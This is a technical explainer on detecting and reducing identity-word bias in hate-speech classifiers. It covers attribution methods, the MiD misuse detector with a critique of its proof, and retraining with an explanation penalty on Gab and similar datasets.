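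The larger $N$ is, the less the score depends on the particular sentence. If the neighbourhood covers the whole text, the score is the word's average effect over all texts that contain it. Jin and colleagues sampled contexts from a language model, trained on the same data as the classifier, because most phrases are too rare in that data to provide enough real ones. With data from a site like Gab, the words sampled around "Muslim" will presumably often be hostile, so SOC doesn't fully separate the word from the words it tends to appear with there.

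Kennedy and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary by each word's average SOC score across their Gab test posts. The top 20 words for an ordinary BERT classifier included "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mosques", "homosexuality" and "mexican", along with many slurs. The list also included "Niro" and "nitrous", probably because BERT splits rare words into pieces and these two begin like a racial slur, so a person still has to read the list before using it.

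SOC is also slow. Occlusion needs one extra run of the classifier per word, but SOC needs two runs for every sampled context. A 20-word comment with ten samples per word takes 400 runs.

### Gradients and attention

Gradient scores take much less computation, because one calculation covers all the words in a text. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if one of these numbers changed slightly. Each word therefore has hundreds of gradient values, which the developer must combine into one score.

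Taking the mean of a word's values keeps the sign, which is meant to show whether the word counts for or against a label, but large positive and negative values can cancel out. For example, 3 and −3 have a mean of 0, while their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 4.2. An L2 score therefore shows how strongly the output responds to a word, but not in which direction.

Refinements of the plain gradient include input × gradient, which multiplies each gradient value by the matching number in the embedding, and integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. On BERT, Wang and colleagues measured 0.026 seconds per comment for a plain gradient and 0.33 seconds for occlusion. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, the times were 0.24 and 4.2 seconds.

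Attanasio and colleagues looked for suspect words in BERT's attention weights instead. BERT builds up its representation of a word by mixing in information from the whole text, and the attention weights determine how much each word contributes. If a word draws mainly on itself, its representation hardly depends on the sentence around it. Entropy measures how widely the attention of word $i$ is spread:

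$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{i,j} \log a_{i,j}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the share of word $i$'s attention that goes to word $j$. In a text of four words, evenly spread attention has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If 97% of a word's attention goes to itself, the entropy is 1.28. The difference is small because the team's calculation makes the weights more even before taking the entropy.

One experiment trained ordinary BERT classifiers on three datasets: misogynistic tweets in English, misogynistic tweets in Italian, and English tweets with many kinds of hate. The training texts were then run through each classifier again to find the ten words with the lowest average entropy in each dataset, excluding very rare words. About 20 of the 30 words are slurs, insults or sexual terms. The others include "shut", "trying", "okay" and the Italian for "beautiful". "Girls" is the only neutral name for a group, so a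 developer who corrected only these words would leave "Muslim", "gay" and "women" uncorrected.

The words on these lists occur almost exclusively in hateful texts (96% of the time for "shut"). Attanasio and colleagues conclude that the more a word is concentrated in one class of the training data, the less context BERT uses to represent it. That would explain why slurs come first, since most neutral group names also occur in many harmless texts.

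Such a list is still useful because it can reveal cues that few people would have thought of, such as "okay" and "trying", which look spurious. Classifiers can also misuse slurs. For example, the ordinary BERT classifier flagged a harmless tweet that quoted a crude insult from a song. Attanasio and colleagues warn that the lists are incomplete and recommend them only as a starting point for finding problems. They mainly use attention entropy as a training penalty, which needs no list.

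### Cues larger than a word

A classifier can also rely on a phrase or a style of writing. In a dataset full of political arguments, "The wall is" may occur mostly in hateful posts, although the phrase itself is not hateful. To find such patterns, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method from *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022). The method first learns a grammar, a set of rules that divide a sentence into phrases, the phrases into smaller phrases, and these into words. Training adjusts the rules to make the observed texts as probable as possible, so nobody has to mark up the sentences by hand. The team then looked for phrase structures that had high mutual information with the hateful label.

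Of the 180 patterns examined, 8.8% were absolute expressions such as "all the" and "any other", 7.2% were hashtags before insulting words, 6.7% were aggressive actions, and 2.8% were text in capitals. The rest had no clear theme, and the patterns differed from one dataset to another. Some patterns are good evidence of misuse. A classifier should react to "kill yourself", for example, which counts as an aggressive action.

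To separate good evidence from spurious cues, Zhang and colleagues defined a score called relative spuriousness:

$$\text{RS} = D_{\text{local}} - D_{\text{global}}$$

$D_{\text{local}}$ is the drop in the label's probability when the pattern is missing, for a classifier trained on one dataset. $D_{\text{global}}$ is the average drop for classifiers trained on each of the nine datasets. If $D_{\text{local}}$ is 0.25 for "The wall is" and $D_{\text{global}}$ is 0.05, the pattern's relative spuriousness is the difference, 0.20. Most patterns had positive scores below 0.2, so the classifiers relied little on them despite their strong statistical link to hate. Correcting every pattern that correlates with the label would therefore be mostly wasted effort.

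The subtraction only works for cues that are specific to one dataset. Identity words correlate with hate in almost all nine datasets, so a classifier's reliance on "Jew" would appear in both terms and largely cancel out. Zhang and colleagues handle identity words separately and use this test only for the larger patterns.

Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model read batches of training texts without their labels and write each pattern it finds as a line of code that is true or false for any text, such as "contains a religious keyword" or "uses 'you' often". On Civil Comments this produced 1,695 candidate rules. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the researchers checked which rules correlated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and kept the ten best. Six of the ten contain identity terms, and together they cover six of the eight groups that human annotators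 had marked, all but "male" and "female".

The researchers then tested whether classifiers use these cues. One language model rewrote comments to remove cues while keeping the meaning, and a second model checked the rewrites. Removing racial or ethnic names lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 48.5 percentage points on average, and removing religious keywords lowered it by 43.0. These figures are upper limits because each rewrite removed all the cues in a comment at once, possibly including an insult next to the group's name. In a stricter test that removed one cue at a time, nine of the ten cues still affected BERT.

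The biggest drop, 66.8 points, came from removing words like "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence of toxicity. A test can therefore show that a classifier uses a word without showing that it shouldn't. Researchers disagree about when a classifier is wrong to rely on a word. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* describes one view, that every correlation between a label and a simple feature, such as a single word, is spurious. Jacob Eisenstein argues that such correlations arise naturally in most language tasks, and that telling which are harmful requires knowledge of the subject. His view fits toxicity better, since some words are abusive. Cai and colleagues try to avoid the problem with an automatic misuse detector that first checks how often a word occurs in false positives.

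### Whether attribution scores reveal bias

Anyone who builds a list from attribution scores assumes that a high score means the classifier relies on the word. To test attribution methods, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on random sequences of words or punctuation marks with random labels. The classifiers performed at chance level, so over many sequences no position or symbol should have scored higher than the others.

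With ModernBERT, plain gradients picked out the first position far too often, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. Averaging a word's score over many sentences should reduce the effect of position, but it can't remove a method's bias towards particular words, so it makes sense to check a suspicious word with a second method.

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether attribution reveals bias. They used Civil Comments and a second collection of comments from Jigsaw to study race (black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). They left out comments with slurs for these groups because slurs can be fair evidence of toxicity.

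The team tested two kinds of model. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which turn a whole text into numbers for a classifier to use, and the team trained them on labelled comments. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are decoders, which generate text word by word, and the team simply asked them whether a comment was toxic. The team also tested versions it had tried to make fairer with six training methods for the encoders and three kinds of prompt for the decoders.

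For each prediction, they calculated attributions in up to 16 ways, including occlusion, several forms of attention, and gradient methods with both means and L2 norms. A comment's reliance score was the largest attribution among its identity words, ignoring the sign. They then correlated this score with individual unfairness, which is the change in the predicted probability when another group's name replaces the original one. They did this separately for each group and predicted label, and averaged the absolute correlations. A result of 1 would mean that attribution perfectly tracks how much a prediction depends on which group the comment names, and 0 would mean that it doesn't track this at all.

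The table gives some of the results for race on Civil Comments.

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP (masks many combinations of words) | 0.21 | 0.02 |
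| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion and the L2 gradient scores were the most reliable across models, groups and datasets. Averaging the same gradients was nearly useless, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of getting the direction of each word's effect right. Attention did well on BERT but poorly on Qwen3-4B.

Squaring the correlations shows that attribution accounts for about 44% of the variation in unfairness with the best method on BERT, but only 10% with the best method on Qwen3-4B. Attribution is therefore good enough to pick out comments for a closer look, at least with BERT, but not to certify that a single prediction is fair.

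Occlusion is also somewhat favored, because masking a group's name is similar to swapping it. The two can still produce different results. A classifier that reacts equally strongly to "black" and "white" relies heavily on both words, but swapping one for the other doesn't change its output. SOC was not among the 16 variants, so the good results for plain occlusion support SOC only indirectly.

Faithfulness is a poor guide to choosing an attribution method for detecting bias. A method is faithful if masking its top-scoring words changes the prediction a lot. DecompX was the most faithful method on BERT, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Faithfulness tests consider all the words in a text, so a method can do well on them even if it is wrong about the group's name. Attribution was also unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers, even when it gave good results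 within one.

Wang and colleagues also tested the explanations on people in a small study of 48 comments. Annotators looked at highlighted words and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated best with measured unfairness when the highlights came from occlusion without signs (0.43) or from attention (0.40). They rated input × gradient with L2 norms easiest to interpret, but its correlation was only 0.12, so people may well prefer an explanation that doesn't help them find bias.

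### Asking a language model to judge bias

It would be easier to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this with 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made on comments about race. In one version, the judge answered yes or no when asked whether stereotypes had influenced the prediction. In the other, it named the five words that had influenced the prediction most, and the researchers counted the prediction as biased if they included an identity word. For comparison, the researchers flagged the half of the predictions with the highest L2 gradient scores for identity words. Unfairness is scored from 0 to 100.

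| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| L2 gradient, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no answers were misleading, because the few predictions it flagged were much fairer than the others. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the 399 predictions it flagged accounted for only about 17% of the total unfairness. The half of predictions with the highest gradient scores accounted for 98%.

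The comparison somewhat favours the gradient. The researchers gave it a list of race words and set it to flag half the predictions, whereas the yes-or-no judges had no list and could flag any number. But when the judges named five words instead of answering yes or no, they flagged about as many predictions as the gradient did and still separated fair from unfair predictions much less well. Both judges are open models from 2025, so stronger current models might do better.

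### Attribution after corrective training

If developers use attribution scores to find a fault and then train the classifier to lower those same scores, a low score may no longer be good evidence that the fault is gone. Explanations can be manipulated so that identity terms get low scores even though the predictions still depend on them.

Wang and colleagues tested how serious this is by training BERT classifiers to reduce the attribution of race words, then repeating the detection test. Occlusion still revealed bias, as did the L2 versions of plain gradients, input × gradient and DeepLift. DeepLift is a related method that compares the network's activity on a text with its activity on a neutral input. Attention became much worse at revealing bias, especially in classifiers trained to reduce attention to the race words. Integrated gradients also became less informative when the training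 had used a gradient method. A developer who has trained a classifier to reduce one attribution score should therefore check for remaining bias with a different one, preferably occlusion, and confirm the result with identity swaps.

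## The automatic misuse detector, step by step

The automatic misuse detector (MiD) of Cai and colleagues builds a debiasing list while the classifier is still training, without human input. It first finds words that occur in many false positives, then uses SOC to check whether the classifier's reliance on those words explains the mistakes. Cai and colleagues object to lists written in advance because the words that a classifier misuses depend on the dataset and the training settings. The misused words may even change with the random seed, a number that determines, for example, the order in which the classifier sees the texts.

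### The procedure

The first step uses the false positive proportion (FPP). For a word $w$, this is the share of all texts containing $w$ that are false positives:

$$\text{FPP}_w = \frac{FP_w}{FP_w + FN_w + TP_w + TN_w}$$

Among the texts that contain the word, $FP_w$ and $FN_w$ are the numbers of false positives and false negatives, $TP_w$ is the number of hateful texts that the classifier flags, and $TN_w$ is the number of harmless texts that it does not flag. The false positive rate (FPR) is $FP_w$ divided by the number of harmless texts only, so the FPP is never larger than the FPR.

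On the Gab Hate Corpus, the detector ran during the first 1,000 training iterations, each of which adjusts the classifier's weights once. It works as follows:

1. Every 50 iterations, compute each word's FPP from the classifier's current predictions.
2. Keep the ten most recent values for each word.
3. Make a word a candidate if at least seven of these values exceed 0.65, and drop it again if the number falls below seven.
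4. Compute each candidate's SOC score, and add the word to the debiasing list if the score exceeds 0.45.

Cai and colleagues check repeatedly because a classifier may correct an early mistake by itself, and they want to interfere as little as possible. A word needs seven high values, so none can become a candidate before iteration 350. Once a word is on the list, it stays there even if its SOC score later falls below 0.45.

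The paper defines SOC using the classifier's probability, which runs from 0 to 1, and the detector averages a word's score over texts the classifier got wrong. A score of 0.45 therefore means masking the word lowers the probability of hate by 45 percentage points on average. Cai and colleagues also describe a simpler way to vary the surrounding words, by masking some at random instead of having a language model replace them.

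The FPP filter comes first because it takes almost no extra computation. The classifier already makes predictions during training, so the detector only has to count them. SOC takes far more computation. With the 20 samples per word that Kennedy and colleagues used to analyse their classifier, checking every word in the 22,036 training posts once would take about 17.6 million runs if the posts averaged 20 words each, and the detector makes 20 checks. The filter leaves only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for SOC, or roughly 60 of the approximately 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary.

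### One word from start to finish

Suppose 60 training posts contain "immigrants", and the annotators labelled 9 of them hateful and 51 harmless. At iteration 200, the classifier flags 44 of the harmless posts. The word's FPP is 44/60, or 0.73, and its FPR is 44/51, or 0.86. The table uses invented counts to track the word over ten checks.

| Iteration | False positives | FPP | Values above 0.65 so far |
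|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 150 | 41 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 200 | 44 | 0.73 | 2 |
| 250 | 36 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 300 | 42 | 0.70 | 3 |
| 350 | 45 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 400 | 43 | 0.72 | 5 |
| 450 | 40 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 500 | 41 | 0.68 | 7 |

At iteration 500, "immigrants" becomes a candidate, and SOC measures how much it contributes to the 41 current false positives. In one post, the average probability of hate is 0.85 with the word and 0.25 with it masked, a contribution of 0.60. In another post, which also contains a swear word, masking "immigrants" lowers the average probability only from 0.90 to 0.62, a contribution of 0.28. If the average contribution over all 41 posts is 0.52, the detector adds "immigrants" to the list.

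Suppose "border" occurs in 30 posts, nearly all of which also mention immigrants. Its FPP is high at the same checks, so it becomes a candidate too. But masking "border" lowers the probability by only 0.06 on average, so the word stays off the list.

If a candidate fails the SOC test, the detector can test it again at later checks, as long as its FPP stays high. If "immigrants" had scored 0.40 and its next three FPP values had been 0.50, only six of its ten most recent FPP values would have exceeded 0.65 at iteration 650, so it would no longer have been a candidate.

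### Whether FPP can stand in for attribution

Cai and colleagues defend the filter with two propositions. According to Proposition 1, if a word's average contribution to false positives exceeds a threshold $\tau$, its FPP also exceeds $\tau$. If this were true, a filter set at $\tau$ would never miss a word that SOC would catch.

A word can cause false positives and still have a low FPP. Suppose a word occurs in 100 texts, of which the classifier gets 95 right and wrongly flags 5. In each of those five, the probability of hate is 0.9 with the word and 0.3 without it. The word contributes 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.45, and without it the classifier would not have flagged any of the five. Yet the word's FPP is only 5/100, or 0.05.

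The proof goes wrong in the middle. It starts correctly from the difference in average scores, where $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the classifier's probability for text $x$ and $x \setminus w$ is the text with the word masked:

$$\mathbb{E}_{FP_w}[\mathcal{M}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{FP_w}[\mathcal{M}(x \setminus w)] > \tau$$

From this it concludes that

$$\Pr(x \in FP_w \mid w) - \Pr(x \in FP_w \mid \bar{w}) > \tau$$

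where $\bar{w}$ means that the word is masked. The first line averages over texts that are already false positives. The second is about how often a text containing the word becomes one, which depends on all 100 texts. The scores of five false positives can't determine how many other texts the classifier got right. To connect the two lines, the paper argues only that a higher average score makes a text more likely to count as hateful. That may give the direction of the effect, but it doesn't carry over the amount $\tau$.

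A weaker claim does hold. A word that pushes scores up in every context will tend to have a high FPP, provided that most texts containing it are harmless. Suppose the word contributes more than $\tau$ on average across all the texts that contain it, including those the classifier gets right. Then the average score of these texts also exceeds $\tau$. If nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, this average is about the share of texts the classifier flags. Some of the flagged texts really are hateful, so the FPP exceeds $\tau$ minus the share of true positives. A word that misleads the classifier only in some contexts, such as "black" in news about ethnic conflict, may have a low FPP.

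Even if Proposition 1 were valid, it would only guarantee an FPP above 0.45, whereas the filter requires 0.65. Cai and colleagues set the higher threshold to make up for a term they drop from the proof, the rate at which texts would be false positives without the word. They found both thresholds by grid search, trying many combinations of values, so the gap of 0.20 is not an estimate of that rate.

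Proposition 2, that a high FPP does not show that a word caused the errors, is correct. If two words always appear together, they have the same FPP, even if the classifier relies on one and ignores the other. Words rarely overlap completely, but partial overlap is enough to cause the same problem, as with "border" above. A rare word can also have a high FPP by chance, since two false positives in three texts give an FPP of 0.67. The published procedure sets no minimum number of texts in which a word must appear.

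Ravuru and Srivastava had a similar problem with interjections, the only one of their ten cues that failed the stricter test on BERT. The average toxicity probability of comments with interjections fell by 24.3 points when the rewrites removed all the cues together, so other cues in the same comments must have accounted for much of the drop. In MiD, the SOC test is meant to filter out words that merely appear alongside the ones influencing the prediction.

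The filter is thus a heuristic that needs experimental support. Cai and colleagues plotted the average attribution and average FPP of the listed words during training. Both fell sharply when the correction began, and they fluctuated similarly from about iteration 1,500. Since the correction acts directly on attribution, the joint fall is decent evidence that reliance on these words had been causing false positives. But after the correction ended, attribution rose slightly while FPP kept falling.

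More importantly, these are averages over a group of words at different times. A filter works only if, at any one time, words with high attribution also have high FPPs. A developer could test this by running SOC on a random sample of words that failed the filter. If many of them score above 0.45, the filter is missing too many words. Cai and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Words the filter cannot find

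Some words can't pass the filter, however badly the classifier treats them. Let $h_w$ be the share of texts containing $w$ that are hateful. Only harmless texts can be false positives, so

$$\text{FPP}_w = \text{FPR}_w \times (1 - h_w) \leq 1 - h_w$$

An FPP above 0.65 is therefore impossible if 35% or more of the texts with the word are hateful.

This is a serious restriction on real data. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports counts of toxic comments for several words in the Wikipedia collection of Dixon and colleagues. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these counts.

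| Word | Comments | Toxic | Highest possible FPP | FPR needed to pass 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 868 | 57.4% | 0.426 | impossible |
| homosexual | 202 | 34.4% | 0.656 | 99% |
| Mexican | 116 | 21.6% | 0.784 | 83% |
| blind | 257 | 14.8% | 0.852 | 76% |
| black | 1,123 | 13.1% | 0.869 | 75% |

On these comments, MiD could never list "gay", the best-known example of the problem, even if the classifier flagged every harmless comment containing it. It could list "homosexual" only if the classifier flagged nearly all the harmless comments containing that word. The more often people attack a group, the harder it is for MiD to list that group's name.

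The same arithmetic applies to "homosexual" and "transgender", which MiD did not list on the Gab data although the classifier misused both. Cai and colleagues attribute the omissions to the words' low FPPs. They explain that the classifier's wrong reasons mostly led to right predictions in these cases, a kind of misuse they had chosen not to address.

That may be so, but the omission could be more harmful than it sounds. Suppose 100 posts contain a word, 40 of them are hateful, and the classifier flags all 100. It is right about the 40 hateful posts for the wrong reasons, and it wrongly flags all 60 harmless ones. Yet the FPP is only 0.60, the maximum possible for this word, so the word stays off the list. If only 5 of the 100 posts were hateful, the word would make the list once the classifier flagged 66 of the 95 harmless ones. Cai and colleagues do not report how many posts with "homosexual"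 or "transgender" are hateful, so it is unclear whether this ceiling on the FPP kept the words off the list or the classifier simply flagged few of the harmless posts. The false positive rates for these words would show which explanation is right.

Replacing FPP with FPR would remove the ceiling, but the filter would then let in many slurs, which are usually fair evidence of hate. If 95 of 100 posts with a slur are hateful and the classifier also flags the other 5, the slur's FPR is 1 and its FPP is 0.05. A sensible compromise would be to search the whole vocabulary with FPP and check the FPR of known identity terms separately.

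The threshold of 0.65 also works only with a classifier that flags many texts. With an ordinary loss, a classifier that judges a text by a single word would flag texts containing the word only if more than half of them were hateful, so the FPP would be below 0.5. But Kennedy and colleagues gave each hateful Gab post ten times the weight of a harmless one, because hateful posts are rare. With that weighting, the same classifier would flag every text containing the word if more than one in eleven were hateful, and the FPP could reach 0.91. Cai and colleagues do not state how they weighted the posts, but 62% of their classifier's flags on test posts were wrong after the first 1,000 iterations. A classifier that flags fewer texts will probably need a lower threshold.

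Cai and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to words that cause false negatives. The ceiling would then be the share of hateful texts, $h_w$. Only 8.8% of posts in the Gab training data are hateful, so hardly any ordinary word could get near 0.65.

### The list for the Gab Hate Corpus

MiD listed 32 words. Cai and colleagues compare them with the 25-word manual list of Kennedy and colleagues.

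| List | Words |
|---|---|
| Both (12) | muslim, muslims, islam, islamic, jew, jews, jewish, gay, white, whites, black, blacks |
| MiD only (20) | immigrant, immigrants, migrants, african, left, leftist, liberal, liberals, democrats, communist, racist, nazi, traitor, terrorist, corrupt, homo, fucking, rap, slave, gender |
| Manual only (13) | woman, women, lesbian, transgender, homosexual, homosexuality, mexican, africans, brown, race, religion, allah, democrat |

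The overlap of 12 out of 25 is hard to interpret because nobody knows which words the classifier actually misuses, so the manual list can't be treated as the correct answer. MiD found seven of the ten manual words that also predict hate on the Stormfront forum, but only five of the other fifteen. Most of the overlap therefore consists of words that predict hate on both sites.

Of the 13 omitted words, "race" and "brown" had low attribution in the uncorrected classifier, so by Cai and colleagues' reasoning they needed little correction. Cai and colleagues prefer a short list because correcting one word also affects words with similar meanings. "Homosexuality" and "mexican" look more like words the detector should have caught. Both were among the 20 words with the highest average SOC scores in Kennedy and colleagues' BERT classifier, which suggests that the FPP filter excluded them. This is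 weak evidence because the two teams trained separate classifiers and divided the corpus differently.

Some of the additions are clear improvements. The manual list lacks "immigrants" and "migrants", which name groups often targeted on a far-right site. The political words fit the site too, although "left" is also the past tense of "leave".

Other differences look arbitrary. MiD lists "democrats" and "african", whereas the manual list has "democrat" and "africans". BERT has separate vocabulary entries for singular and plural, so one form can pass a threshold when the other doesn't. This may do little harm in practice, because the later correction also cut the attribution of "homosexual" and "transgender" by more than half, even though neither word was listed.

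The list is also sensitive to the thresholds. When Cai and colleagues raised both, only "muslims", "islam", "jews", "communist", "racist" and "homo" remained. "Gay" and "black" dropped out, and three of the six remaining words were not on the manual list. The team trained the classifier ten times with different seeds, but the paper prints only one list for the standard thresholds. It would be useful to know which words came up every time.

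The timing of detection may also matter. Cai and colleagues report an average FPP of about 0.3 for the 25 manual words in a biased classifier. Twelve words at 0.65 would bring the average to 0.31 even if the other thirteen never appeared in a false positive. The most likely explanation is that the detector caught the twelve earlier in training, when the classifier made more errors. If so, further ordinary training might have fixed part of the problem.

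### What to review before using the list

In the published framework, the list goes straight into the correction stage. But a developer can pause training after iteration 1,000 and quickly read the 32 words and a sample of the false positives for each.

Reading the flagged posts comes first, because a high FPP can also result from bad labels. The detector counts a flagged post as a mistake whenever the annotators called it harmless, and annotators of this corpus often disagreed. If several of the supposed false positives for "traitor" turn out to be hateful, the labels need correcting rather than the classifier's treatment of the word.

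The posts also show which word the detector found. BERT splits uncommon words into pieces, so "rap" could be the music or the beginning of "raping", and "homo" could be an insult or the beginning of "homophobic". Deciding to reduce the influence of an insult is very different from deciding to reduce the influence of a word that people use to object to insults.

The distinction between use and mention matters for "Nazi" and "racist". *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) distinguishes texts that use hateful language to express hate from texts that mention it, for example to criticise it. Someone who replies "that's a racist thing to say" is opposing hate, so if most false positives for "racist" are replies of this kind, the word belongs on the list. "Nazi" is harder to judge because it is fair evidence of hate when used as an insult, so a milder correction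 might be better than removing the word's influence altogether. "Fucking" is often just emphasis, and a reviewer may reasonably decide that it provides little evidence of hate or its absence.

Group names can also be legitimate evidence that a post is hateful. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, argue that some hateful statements depend on the group they name. Calling someone a terrorist because he is Muslim draws on a specific stereotype, and replacing "Muslim" with "Jew" changes the meaning. The team took about two million Gab posts that each named one group, swapped in the names of 64 others, and used the language model GPT-2 to rank the versions by likelihood. The original version came first in 2.9% of posts, compared with about 1.5% by chance. By this measure, few posts are tied closely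 to one group. Still, MiD lists both "muslim" and "terrorist", and a classifier that gave no weight to either would have little evidence left for recognising this stereotype. A cautious reviewer might keep "muslim" on the list, take "terrorist" off, and check how well the classifier then detects such posts.

Some non-group words on the list may be artefacts of how the researchers gathered the data, like "football" in the tweets that Wiegand and colleagues examined. Gab's posts are a random sample, so "corrupt" and "slave" probably reflect what its users argue about, but a list from a keyword-based dataset may contain many artefacts. These are usually safe to keep on the list, since a post's topic is no reason to call it hateful.

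The list also omits words that belong on it. The absence of "woman" and "women" is evidence about this classifier on Gab, but little evidence about other data. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) cites a detector that labelled "You are a good woman" sexist. A reviewer should compute the FPR and the hateful share for every identity term they care about, especially terms whose hateful share is 35% or more. Adding missing word forms, such as "africans" beside "african", is easy, but each correction also affects related words.

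Wang and colleagues found that attribution only partly tracks unfair treatment, so borderline words need a second test. If the word names a group, the reviewer can swap in the names of other groups and see whether the labels of harmless posts change. "Fucking" and "corrupt" have no such counterparts, but the reviewer can delete them from the harmless posts that the classifier flagged and count how many are no longer flagged.

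## Retraining with a penalty on the wrong reasons

Once a developer has a debiasing list, they can retrain the classifier so that it relies less on the listed words. Ordinary training won't do this, because a correct answer based on a bad reason adds nothing to the loss. The usual remedy is to add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \cdot \text{penalty}$$

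Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, the penalty measures something the developer wants less of, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. If $\alpha$ is 0, training is the same as without the penalty. If it is very large, the classifier may reach the lowest total loss by neglecting the labels, for instance by giving every text the same score. The methods differ mainly in what they penalise: the attribution of listed words, narrow attention, or differences in output between groups.

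### Penalising the attribution of listed words

Kennedy and colleagues penalise the squared SOC score of every listed word in a text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2$$

Here $S$ is the debiasing list and $\phi(w)$ is the word's SOC score. In the earlier Muslim bakery example, "Muslim" had a score of 1.6. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this adds 0.26 to the loss, more than twice the ordinary loss for giving a harmless sentence a 10% probability of hate. Halving the score cuts the penalty to a quarter. Because the score is squared, the penalty also applies if the classifier treats the word as evidence that a text is harmless.

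The classifier can still use a group's name in context, because SOC averages the name's effect over many possible neighbouring words. Suppose "Muslim" raises the score by 2 next to an insult and lowers it by 2 next to "bakery". If the language model generates both kinds of neighbour equally often, the average is 0 and there is no penalty. Plain occlusion, which Kennedy and colleagues also tried as a penalty, measures the word's effect in the actual sentence, so it penalises both the increase and the decrease.

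On the Gab data, a mild penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) raised accuracy on the harmless news articles from 77.8% to 83.2% and F1 on Gab posts from 67.9 to 69.5. A strong penalty ($\alpha = 1$) raised news accuracy to 90.1% but lowered F1 to 66.7. Out of 12,500 news articles, the classifier wrongly flagged about 2,780 without a penalty and about 1,240 with the strong one.

Deleting the listed words gave almost the same news accuracy as the strong penalty but a lower F1. The main difference was in recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches. Recall was 60.1% with deletion and 69.4% with the strong penalty, so the classifier trained with the penalty caught about 35 more of the 372 hateful test posts.

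On Gab, the strong penalty lowered precision, the share of flags that are correct, from 69.9% to 64.3%. Together with the recall figures, this implies roughly 143 false positives among the 1,214 harmless test posts, up from about 107. The penalty therefore more than halved the false positives on news articles but added some on the site that supplied the training data, so a forum's developers would need to check both kinds of text.

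Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated much of the experiment using the original code. The table compares the results on Gab.

| Training | F1, Kennedy and colleagues | News accuracy, Kennedy and colleagues | F1, Purohit and colleagues | News accuracy, Purohit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
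| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

Most scores were lower in the reproduction, but the mild SOC penalty again improved both measures. The 4-point gain in news accuracy is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (5.7 points), so it is weak evidence by itself. Deleting the words or penalising plain occlusion improved news accuracy much more in both experiments, but lowered F1 somewhat.

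The results for Stormfront did not hold up as well. Kennedy and colleagues found that the strong penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%, but in the reproduction accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. That fall is well within the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that the penalty did harm. The penalty also had less room to improve accuracy, because the ordinary classifier already got more than nine in ten articles right.

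Purohit and colleagues added a Twitter dataset, on which the strong SOC penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4. They don't report news accuracy for this dataset, so the result concerns detection rather than bias.

On the original hardware, one pass through the training data took 5 minutes without a penalty, 13 with the occlusion penalty and 19 with the SOC penalty. Kennedy and colleagues apply the penalty throughout training, whereas Cai and colleagues, who correct the model in stages, apply it only in the middle.

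The penalty also changed which words the classifier relied on. In a ranking of the whole vocabulary by average SOC score, "muslim" fell 1,855 places and "homosexuality" 1,368. "Muhammad" fell 635 places although it wasn't on the list, so the correction spread to related words. But "mexican", which was on the list, started in the top 20 and fell only 51 places.

The words "poisoned", "infection" and "rotting" rose into the top 20, which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier had learned more from context. This is plausible because dehumanising language often uses such words. However, "alive", "ought" and "stayed" also entered the top 20, with "stayed" climbing 5,606 places. These look more like new spurious cues, so the search for misused words is worth repeating after retraining.

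How well an explanation penalty works depends on its word list. When Attanasio and colleagues tested the SOC penalty with "woman" and "women" left off the list, the template scores were slightly worse than with no correction. The list came from the Gab experiment, so without those two words it had little to do with misogyny.

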